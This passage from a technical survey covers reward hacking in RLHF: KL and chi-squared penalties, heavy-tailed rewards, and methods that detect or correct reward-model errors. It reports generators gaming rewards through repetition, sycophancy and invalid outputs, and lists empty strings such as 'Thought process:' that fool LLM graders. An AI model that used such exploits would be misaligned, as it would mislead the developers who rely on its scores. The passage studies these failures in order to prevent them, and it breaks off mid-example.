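It also matters whether a fix keeps the generator close to human text or to the model it started from. Pang and colleagues point out that generators trained by imitation often give high probability to repetitive or very short text. A KL penalty does not discourage a generator from continuing to produce such text, but a discriminator trained on human texts could.

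### How well the KL penalty works

The translation experiments of Pang and colleagues show that the penalty can fail at ordinary settings. Ellipses spread at $\beta = 0.1$. With BLEURT as the reward, repetition grew even at the larger coefficients in the tested range of 0.01 to 0.1. The ellipsis experiment used only one coefficient, so it does not show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the problem.

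The effect of a coefficient of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best generator as halving $\beta$. In the ellipsis experiment, where rewards added up over tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ restrained the generator only weakly. Pang and colleagues note that another group used 0.001, but the two numbers are comparable only if the rewards vary by similar amounts.

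Gao and colleagues tested the penalty more directly by training a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against a reward model of the same size with several penalty weights. They measured true quality with their larger "gold" reward model. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards but no measurable advantage in true quality. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

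The penalty can still be useful, because stopping at the right distance can prevent a great deal of damage. But this result suggests that the penalty does not steer the generator toward better texts at that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their PPO algorithm also restrains each version of the generator from moving far from a recent one. This slowed the growth of the KL divergence and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

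### Rare texts with enormous scores

A limit on KL divergence does not always limit the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, wrote the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. They then asked what happens if $U$ has a heavy tail under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\,P(U > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

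which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any such reward with a finite mean, some generator has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most about

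$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

Suppose the original generator's scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t \geq 1$. Moving one output in a thousand to scores above 10,000 raises the average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the original generator of only 0.02 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same change would raise the average by 10 points, with a divergence of 10 nats.

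If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The generator in the construction therefore gets a very large proxy reward while its true quality barely changes. The closed-form optimum from the previous section is also undefined, because the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

The proof shows that such a generator exists but not that training would find it. In the example, scores above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion, so REINFORCE would practically never sample one. Kwa and colleagues also note that these are only one family of high-scoring generators and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

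They also found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Results on random tokens were less clear. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward does not strictly guarantee light-tailed errors.

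Capping the reward prevents this failure because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. The generator can still game a capped reward. For example, the Sudoku classifier's reward could never exceed 1, but the generator filled its outputs with invalid grids.

### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which the penalty works. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. The closed-form optimum shows why. It multiplies each text's probability by

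$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

and for independent $V$ and $X$ the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. As long as $Z(x)$ is finite, the generator reaches the same true quality that it would have reached with a perfect reward and the same $\beta$.

Independence is a much stronger assumption than it may appear. In a counterexample from the paper, $V$ follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so at every level of quality it averages out to zero. The highest proxy scores nevertheless come from mediocre texts with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre texts, those near 1 need the least luck.)

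Reward models rarely meet the independence condition. The reward for a final 7 was wrong because it went to invalid grids, and padding raises a length-biased score while often making an answer worse. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains this. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

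### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers have proposed a penalty that rises faster. Let $\rho = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which a text has become more probable. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \rho$ over the generator's outputs, while the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho - 1].$$

A text that has become a thousand times more probable contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second.

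Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that $\chi^2$ fits the problem better because it tracks how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's outputs carries over to another generator. They use half of $\chi^2$ as the penalty. At the optimum under this penalty, a reward lead of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta/\beta$ to $\rho$, unless the competing texts already have zero probability. Under a KL penalty, the same lead multiplies $\rho$ by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the $\chi^2$ penalty limits $\rho$ to about 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

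Huang and colleagues make a small change to DPO, replacing $\log \rho$ in its loss with $\rho + \log \rho$, which corresponds to using both penalties at once. They prove that, with this change, the amount of rating data needed to match a given good generator depends on how well the reference model's outputs cover that generator. For ordinary DPO, it depends on the worst-covered generator that training could produce. They also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO does not, in general, provide such a guarantee.

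The proof assumes that the rated texts come from the reference model, that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the optimal generator. The error bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward. This factor is about 22,000 when $R_{\max} = 5$. The guarantee is therefore more useful for understanding how the need for data grows than for deciding how much data to collect.

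*Correlated Proxies* derives a chi-squared penalty from a different starting point, the correlation $c$ between proxy and true rewards on the reference model's outputs. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy is then $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an uncorrelated error with variance 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new generator can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Solving for the true reward gives

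$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

This holds even if the error depends on quality in a complicated way, as long as the generator writes only texts that the reference model could write. A developer can estimate $c$ from ratings of the reference model's outputs.

In best-of-N sampling, $\chi^2$ is $N^2/(2N-1) - 1$, and the guarantee disappears at modest values of N. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true reward, picking the best of 16 texts raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.66. At 64 texts it no longer guarantees any gain. In general, $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$, so a run that ends 10 nats from the reference model has a $\chi^2$ above 22,000. The proxy would then have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the bound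 guaranteed any true gain, and no realistic run achieves that.

The evidence from training is positive but slight. The researchers trained language models against a small reward model and measured true reward with a larger one. They ran five random seeds for each setting and reported results at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
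|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse. This is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, because they compared generators at equal distances from the reference model. The chi-squared penalty led by 0.13, only half the variation between KL runs. Its good performance over a wider range of coefficients may be a more useful advantage. The larger reward model was also an imperfect standard, because a generator could exploit it too with enough optimization.

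A penalty can cover changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as changes in its choices. *Correlated Proxies* reports clearer benefits from this broader penalty outside text, in simulations of traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing. For a chatbot that writes one answer, it is equivalent to penalizing changes in choices alone. The two penalties may differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

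### Staying within the data

A stricter rule would forbid the generator from leaving the support of the data, meaning the texts with a nonzero probability of occurring in it. This rule has no effect when applied to a language model's own distribution, because the model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A useful constraint needs either a threshold, such as a maximum for $\rho$, or a finite list of allowed texts. Best-of-N satisfies both, since it never makes a text more than $N$ times as probable and always returns one of the $N$ texts sampled from the reference model.

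Aouad and colleagues provide a recent theoretical case for this kind of restriction. To show that their limit on the possible gain is nearly attainable, they construct a method that chooses only among rated texts. Given $M$ comparisons, it takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ texts (about 770 for 300,000 comparisons), compares every pair, and picks the relevant text that won most often. As the data and the KL budget grow, its gain comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit for any method. The method works even with noisy labels, as long as they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

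The model behind this result favors staying within the data because it assumes that the true rewards of different texts are independent. Under that assumption, ratings give no information about an unrated text, so moving outside the rated set cannot help. Real reward models, however, learn features that carry over to new texts, and a working assistant has to answer prompts for which nobody has rated any answers.

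The paper's 2026 experiments also used only a fixed set of texts, with 600 answers from a Qwen3-4B model to each of 1,000 prompts, so they do not test whether training a generator under a support constraint would avoid exploits better than training it with a KL penalty.

Conservative Q-learning, a related method from other areas of reinforcement learning, lowers the estimated value of actions outside the training data. Pang and colleagues mention it as a possibility for text but say it needs extensive tuning.

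### Choosing β, and what the restraint costs

All these methods have a setting for how far the generator may move, and the proxy reward is a poor guide for choosing it. Pang and colleagues used the proxy reward to choose $\beta$ for their Sudoku generators. They conclude that developers may need a separate evaluator to choose the setting, and that tuning with one is difficult.

Theory offers partial guidance on how tightly to constrain the generator. *Correlated Proxies* recommends multiplying the square root of $\chi^2$ by the standard deviation of the proxy reward times $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a better-correlated proxy needs less restraint. The coefficients tried in its text experiments went as low as a ten-thousandth of that standard deviation, which the formula would recommend only for an almost perfect correlation. Aouad and colleagues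 derive a rule in which the KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the rule includes an unknown constant for how widely the ratings apply. Huang and colleagues prove that a good coefficient exists for their method but say it is unclear how to find it from data, because it depends on the true reward.

A developer can train with several values of $\beta$ and ask people to compare each resulting model's outputs with the reference model's. About 400 comparisons per value give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large loss of quality but not a small one. This takes far fewer comparisons than the tens of thousands often used to train a reward model. However, raters may not recognize a sycophantic answer as a fault if it confirms a misconception they share.

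Strictly limiting how far the generator can move also prevents improvements. In AgreeSum, the task of summarizing several articles at once, human-written summaries were scarce, so a generator trained by imitation had few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning was attractive because checking whether a summary is faithful is easier than writing one. Pang and colleagues expect the same to be true of stories, style changes, and code. If the reference model rarely writes good text, a penalty that keeps a bad pattern from becoming a thousand times more common also prevents that increase for a good pattern.

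### Patterns that are already common

A limit on distance from the reference model is weakest against patterns that the model already produces often. If a pattern appears in half of the reference model's outputs, including it in every output only doubles its probability. This adds 0.7 nats of KL divergence, which reduces the reward by 0.07 points at $\beta = 0.1$.

The table extends the worked example from the previous section, in which texts with a worthless pattern get a reward of 1.0 and all others get 0.2. It shows the share of outputs that contain the pattern at the optimum when each penalty has a weight of 0.1. The penalty in the chi-squared column is half of $\chi^2$. These shares hold if human texts and demonstrations contain the pattern as often as the reference model's outputs do.

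| Share before training | Reward-weighted demonstrations | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty | Likelihood mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 75% | 88% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 97% | 88% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | over 99% | 90% |

A weight of 0.1 is not equally strict for each penalty, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The columns show how much a pattern's initial rarity limits its final share. With the chi-squared penalty or reward-weighted demonstrations, a pattern's final share is roughly proportional to its starting share as long as it remains rare. With likelihood mixing, the starting share hardly affects the final share. No method in the table holds back the pattern that starts at 20%.

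Long answers, lists and agreement with the user are all common in ordinary assistants, so these methods do little to stop a reward from making them more common. A much larger $\beta$ would slow the increase, but it would also keep the generator from learning most of what the developer wanted. Even then, the generator would still show these habits as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

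Small increases in rare patterns also add very little to the KL penalty. If an assistant mentioned goblins in one answer in 1,000, the 175% rise that OpenAI reported would add 0.001 nats to the KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, an average reward gain of slightly more than 0.0001 points would offset the penalty.

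## Fixes that find and correct errors in the reward

Developers have to change the reward itself to stop it from encouraging patterns that were common from the start. Many of these changes require them to know what the reward overrates.

### Editing one feature and rescoring

The most direct test scores two versions of a text that differ in a single feature. If $y_i^+$ has the feature and $y_i^-$ lacks it, the estimated effect on the reward is

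$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

A language model usually makes the edits. If any rewrite adds $u$ points to the reward, comparing a rewritten text with its original gives $\tau + u$. The double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used cancels $u$ if both rewrites add about the same amount. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose the same procedure in *RATE*.

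Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used rewritten answers to test a reward model built from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model. They lengthened good answers without changing the content, then shortened the lengthened versions. The reward model scored the longer version higher only 24.6% of the time, so it penalized length. They also wrote long versions that drifted slightly off topic. The reward model scored the on-topic version higher exactly half the time, no better than chance.

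Each such test checks only for an exploit that somebody thought of. A search can also find variants of a known exploit. After finding that graders accept empty openings such as "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million sentences for similar ones. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of a set of grade-school math questions. The search would probably miss a different kind of exploit.

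### Counting patterns during training

Developers can also count patterns in the generator's outputs during training. Pang and colleagues, who already knew which patterns to count, plotted the share of translations with an ellipsis and the share of Sudoku grids ending in 7, and both rose along with the reward. A developer who doesn't know what to look for can compare the frequency of every short phrase with its frequency under the reference model. A phrase that rises from 0.1% to 1% of outputs should appear in about 20 of 2,000 samples instead of 2. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump, even among a million phrases.

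Most phrases on the list will be harmless, because a generator that improves also changes its wording. Some may have spread without earning extra reward, as Choshen and colleagues found with their constant reward. Counting is therefore best used to choose phrases for the editing test. It also misses patterns without a fixed wording, such as flattery or the omission of inconvenient facts. Pang and colleagues call detecting obscure gaming, especially in long texts, a critical direction for future work.

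### Checking against a second judge

A second measure of quality can reveal gaming without identifying the pattern that the generator exploits. Yang and colleagues trained generators on math problems with several reward models and compared the predicted reward with the share of correct final answers. The two measures diverged sharply during training with one reward model, InfoRM. Open-ended dialogue has no answer key, so they had another language model, Qwen3-Max, compare the trained generators' outputs with those of the starting model.

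A second judge is useful only if it does not share the first one's faults. Zhao and colleagues tested graders on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution". The table shows how often each grader accepted these responses and how accurate it was on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of graders that have a reference answer.

| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
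|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Checking with Llama-3-70B would not have revealed that a generator had learned to give empty responses because Qwen2.5-72B accepted them. Larger graders were not safer either. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters offered the best balance between rejecting empty responses and judging ordinary answers well.

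### What benchmark scores predict

The table also shows that a grader's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor predictor of its behavior during training. Qwen2.5-72B graded 94.3% of VerifyBench correctly, but a generator trained with it as the grader stopped solving problems.

Yang and colleagues' math experiments allow a similar comparison for reward models. The first two numeric columns show the share of answer pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, and the last two show the share of problems that the trained generator solved. "Familiar" tests come from the same two problem collections as the rating data, and "other" tests come from five different collections.

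| Reward model | Pairs, familiar | Pairs, other | Generator, familiar | Generator, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

On the other tests, InfoRM ranked pairs slightly better than GoalRM, but its generator's solve rate was 39 percentage points lower. CausalRM is Yang and colleagues' own method, and they may have tuned the competing methods less carefully. That could explain why InfoRM did badly, but not why its ranking accuracy was such a poor predictor of this result.

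*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared its scores with results in use. The scores tracked best-of-N sampling well but were a less reliable guide to PPO training, where it also mattered whether the reward model and the generator came from the same base model. This difference is plausible because best-of-N keeps outputs closer to what an existing model writes. Even with best-of-N, a more accurate reward model can bring only small gains. Lu and colleagues raised a reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. When they used it to pick the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted win rate did not change.

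A low benchmark score is a reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is a weak reason to trust it in training.

### Rating the generator's latest texts

Pang and colleagues say repeated annotation is an effective fix. People rate the generator's newest outputs, developers retrain the reward model on these ratings, and the generator's training continues. Developers don't have to identify the wrongly rewarded pattern in advance, because it appears in the outputs that people rate.

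The Sudoku grids ending in 7 show how this could work. If annotators correctly labeled 1,000 outputs of the trained generator, about 850 would end in 7, and nearly all of those would be invalid. Adding these to the original 500 wrong labels would still leave 37% of the labels for that ending as "valid". With 10,000 new labels, that share would fall to about 6%, and grids ending in 7 would no longer earn much reward.

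Rating outputs is much less effective early in training, when a pattern may appear in only one output per thousand and 1,000 ratings would include about one example. Repeated annotation is efficient only after a pattern has spread, and the model may learn another in the next round of training. Pang and colleagues note that the success of repeated annotation so far depends on having enough money for many rounds of good ratings. Translation needs bilingual annotators or professional translators, which may make frequent rounds unaffordable.

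More ratings also don't help if the raters make the same mistake each time. Annotators who again labeled every grid ending in 7 as valid would add 850 confirmations of the false rule. Pang and colleagues mention that a machine could learn to fool its human evaluators, a possibility discussed in robotics, but they find it unclear what the equivalent in text generation would be. Sycophancy toward raters who share a user's misconception is a good candidate.

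### Adding pairs that isolate a feature

Developers can instead construct comparisons that contradict an accidental correlation. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) do this without identifying the correlated feature. They pair the current prompt with answers to other questions. An answer to that prompt should beat an unrelated one, and two unrelated answers should tie.

To see why the ties help, suppose a reward model's score is $q(x,y) + a(y)$, where $q$ measures how well the answer serves the prompt and $a$ is a bonus for features such as length or lists. Two answers $y'$ and $y''$ that are unrelated to the prompt serve it equally badly, so their scores differ by $a(y') - a(y'')$. Lu and colleagues' version of the method penalizes the squared difference between the two scores. Over many pairs, this penalty is zero only if $a$ is the same for every text.

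The method cannot correct errors that depend on the prompt, such as rewarding an answer for agreeing with a false belief the user has stated. The ties may also do harm where a stock answer is correct. For example, a refusal written for one dangerous request would suit many others, but the added data treats it as unrelated to them. This could explain why Lu and colleagues' version raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 85.9% but lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 81.0%. They had to adapt the method to their setup, so the original may do better.

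*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains a reward model to respond to the qualities that should matter in an answer. A language model identifies these qualities for each question, such as factual accuracy, and edits answers to improve or worsen one of the qualities. The reward model then trains on the edited pairs. Developers don't need a list of spurious features, but they depend on the language model to identify the right qualities.

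### First sentences labeled as failures

Zhao and colleagues repaired their grader with examples like the responses that had fooled it. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labeled these sentences as failures and added them to 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project. The new examples included none of the ten empty responses used for testing.

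A 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader trained on the combined data accepted the test responses 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one response on any question set. It also learned to reject bare punctuation and the word for "solution" in other languages. On ordinary answers, it agreed with human judgments almost as well as a grader trained without the new examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

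That comparison grader started from the same Qwen model and was fine-tuned on only the 160,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning reduced the share of empty responses it accepted from 12.6% to 1.1%, so ordinary graded data had removed most of the problem. The first sentences helped most on a set of general reasoning questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

At rates this low, a generator should gain little from the known exploit. If it always wrote a colon, its average reward would be at most 0.029, less than if it solved 3% of the questions. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a generator against the repaired grader, so they don't know whether it would find another exploit. They say that phrases at the end of a solution, such as those implying that the writer has checked the work, still need to be studied.

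### Giving more weight to relevant ratings

Instead of collecting new data, developers can change how much each existing comparison counts. Let $D(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the rating data and $\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the current generator. Multiplying the loss for each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{D(y_w \mid x)\,D(y_l \mid x)}$$

makes the average over the old data equal, in expectation, to the average over pairs that the current generator would write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recompute such weights and retrain the reward model as the generator changes. They need no new labels and no named pattern. They trained generators on summarization and chatbot data and reported better results than with standard training.

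The cost is that a few comparisons soon dominate. If the two answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, $n$ weighted comparisons carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{(1+\chi^2)^2}$$

unweighted ones, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the current generator from the reference model. For a generator that has moved as far as best-of-16 sampling would take it, 100,000 comparisons are worth about 1,500. The weights are therefore most reliable while the generator is still close to the rated texts and the reward model needs little correction.

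### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A noise-robust loss corrects for raters who sometimes reverse their choices. Let $L_+$ be the usual loss for the recorded choice and $L_-$ the loss if the choice had gone the other way. If a share $e$ of choices are reversed at random, developers can train on

$$\tilde L = \frac{(1-e)\,L_+ - e\,L_-}{1-2e}.$$

When the recorded choice is right, which happens with probability $1-e$, $L_+$ is the loss for the true preference. When it is wrong, the two losses are swapped. Averaging over both cases leaves the loss for the true preference multiplied by $\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]/(1-2e)$, which equals 1. With enough data, the reward model learns what it would have learned from perfect labels.

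Developers have to know $e$ but not the pattern, and the correction assumes that $e$ is the same everywhere. In the first Sudoku experiment, the overall error rate was 0.05%, so an analogous correction would have changed almost nothing. Removing the false rule would have required a separate error rate for grids ending in 7, and anyone who knew that rate could have relabeled the grids instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* applied related corrections to math graders' verdicts and found that the corrections improved the trained generators.

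### Separating length from quality

If developers know which feature misleads the reward model, they can score that feature separately. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives one reward model two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. Training fits the sum $r_Q + r_L$ to the raters' choices, while extra terms in the loss increase $r_L$'s correlation with length and push $r_Q$'s toward zero. The developers then discard $r_L$ and train the generator on $r_Q$.

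Removing the correlation between the reward and a chosen feature, such as length, corrects only for that feature, and it also removes any real connection between the feature and quality. If true quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, a score uncorrelated with length can capture at most 91% of the variation in quality. The loss may be small, but it comes from the cases where an answer needed more detail.

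### Letting the reward model find the irrelevant features

Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to work without a named feature. An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$ and computes the score from all of them. CausalRM divides the information in $h$ between two noisy summaries, $z^c$ for what should affect the reward and $z^{nc}$ for everything else, and computes the score only from $z^c$. The training loss is

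$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each summary can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two summaries together to reproduce $h$. The last term involves an adversary, a small model that predicts the raters' choices from $z^{nc}$. The adversary learns to reduce its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, while the rest of the network learns to raise it, so that $z^{nc}$ retains nothing that predicts the choices.

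This loss seems unable to detect an accidental correlation. If longer answers usually won, length predicts the raters' choices. The loss then rewards keeping information about length in $z^c$ and penalizes leaving it in $z^{nc}$, which is the opposite of the method's purpose. The limit on information may remove weak or redundant signals, but it cannot distinguish a useful signal from a spurious one that predicts choices equally well.

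CausalRM nevertheless did well in the experiments. In one, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the prefix, it was the preferred answer 94% of the time. In the test pairs, each answer had a 30% chance of having the prefix. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue data was 11.4 points lower for a standard reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. If the test prefixes were independent, a model that always chose the answer with the prefix when only one had it would have dropped by about 9 points, so the standard model had evidently learned to rely on the prefix. It is less clear why CausalRM did not.

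Yang and colleagues also trained generators with PPO. In dialogue on familiar data, Qwen3-Max judged the generator trained with CausalRM better than the one trained with a standard reward model 54.8% of the time, worse 12.1% of the time, and tied otherwise. On math, CausalRM led GoalRM by 1.5 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on others, across three runs. Its scores also varied much less with solution length, but that comparison used solutions to different problems, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

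### Rewarding answers that fit the question

Lu and colleagues add a signal for whether an answer addresses its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Features that vary between answers to the same prompt, such as padding, should not help the decoder. The reconstruction error $s(x,y)$ is therefore low for an answer that stays close to the question. The reward model then minimizes

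$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big).$$

This is the ordinary loss with $r + ks$ in place of $r$. An unrestricted reward model that would learn the score $r_0$ from the ordinary loss instead learns $r_0 - ks$, which subtracts points for straying from the prompt.

At the reported settings, the extra term probably acts more like a filter. For the larger model, $k$ was 64,000, so an error difference above 0.005 amounts to more than 320 points of reward. The researchers switched the term off for the about 7% of pairs with differences that large, but much smaller differences would still outweigh any normal gap between scores. The loss is then close to zero for pairs whose preferred answer strayed further from the prompt, so these pairs have almost no effect on training, while pairs whose preferred answer stayed closer have their full effect.

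In the rewriting test, the repaired reward model chose the longer version 48% of the time, close to neutral. It preferred the on-topic version to the off-topic one in only 64.2% of cases. It did slightly worse than the standard model on safety questions because, as Lu and colleagues explain, a refusal can look like an off-topic answer. An answer that merely restates the question might score well, but they report no test of this. They did not use the repaired reward to train a generator by reinforcement learning.

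### Ensembles

Another repair combines several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they differ. If each of $m$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\Big).$$

With $c = 0.5$, five models remove 40% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than half.

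In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used ensembles of reward models both to choose among samples and to train generators. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. Some gaming remained in every case because all the members made similar errors.

The source of an error suggests whether an ensemble can help. Classifiers trained on the first Sudoku dataset would all be trained on the same 500 wrong labels, so they would probably all accept grids ending in 7. In the third version, several classifiers might score the unfamiliar endings differently, and taking the lowest score would then remove much of the undeserved reward.

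Asking one grader several times is a weaker substitute, since every vote has the same biases. Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Compared with a single direct verdict, this raised the share of the empty responses that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 12.6% to 40.4%, but lowered the share that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 66.8% to 50.9%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it does not separate their effects.

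### Written principles

Pang and colleagues suggest hard-coding a set of principles if bias among the raters is unavoidable, as in Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022). In that method, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings. Shapira and colleagues make a similar argument about sycophancy, since a closer fit to ratings that favor agreement would not help.

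A principle against a known pattern is easy to write. For example, "Do not confirm a false statement" is a clear instruction even where most raters would have preferred confirmation. General principles can also cover unknown patterns, but they create new errors. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics encouraged overlong answers, and some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' pleasant-sounding values encouraged sycophancy. Developers can read and correct a principle more easily than a fitted reward model, but they still need a grader that applies it correctly.

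### The smallest penalty that stops a behavior from growing

Developers who can detect an unwanted behavior can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues worked out how many points are needed to keep a behavior from becoming more common than it was under the reference model. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and replace the reward with $r - \lambda A$. At the optimum under a KL penalty, each answer's original probability is multiplied by

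$$e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y))/\beta}.$$

As before, let $p$ be the original share of agreeing answers, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The new share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

This is no larger than $p$ exactly when $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} \leq m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

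$$\lambda^* = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

Training with $\lambda^*$ gives the generator closest in KL divergence to the unpenalized optimum among all generators that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty only shifts probability between answers that agree and answers that correct, and does not change the relative probabilities within each group.

Take the earlier example in which half of the answers agree with the user. Of those, 99% score 0 and 1% score 2, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. At $\beta = 0.25$,

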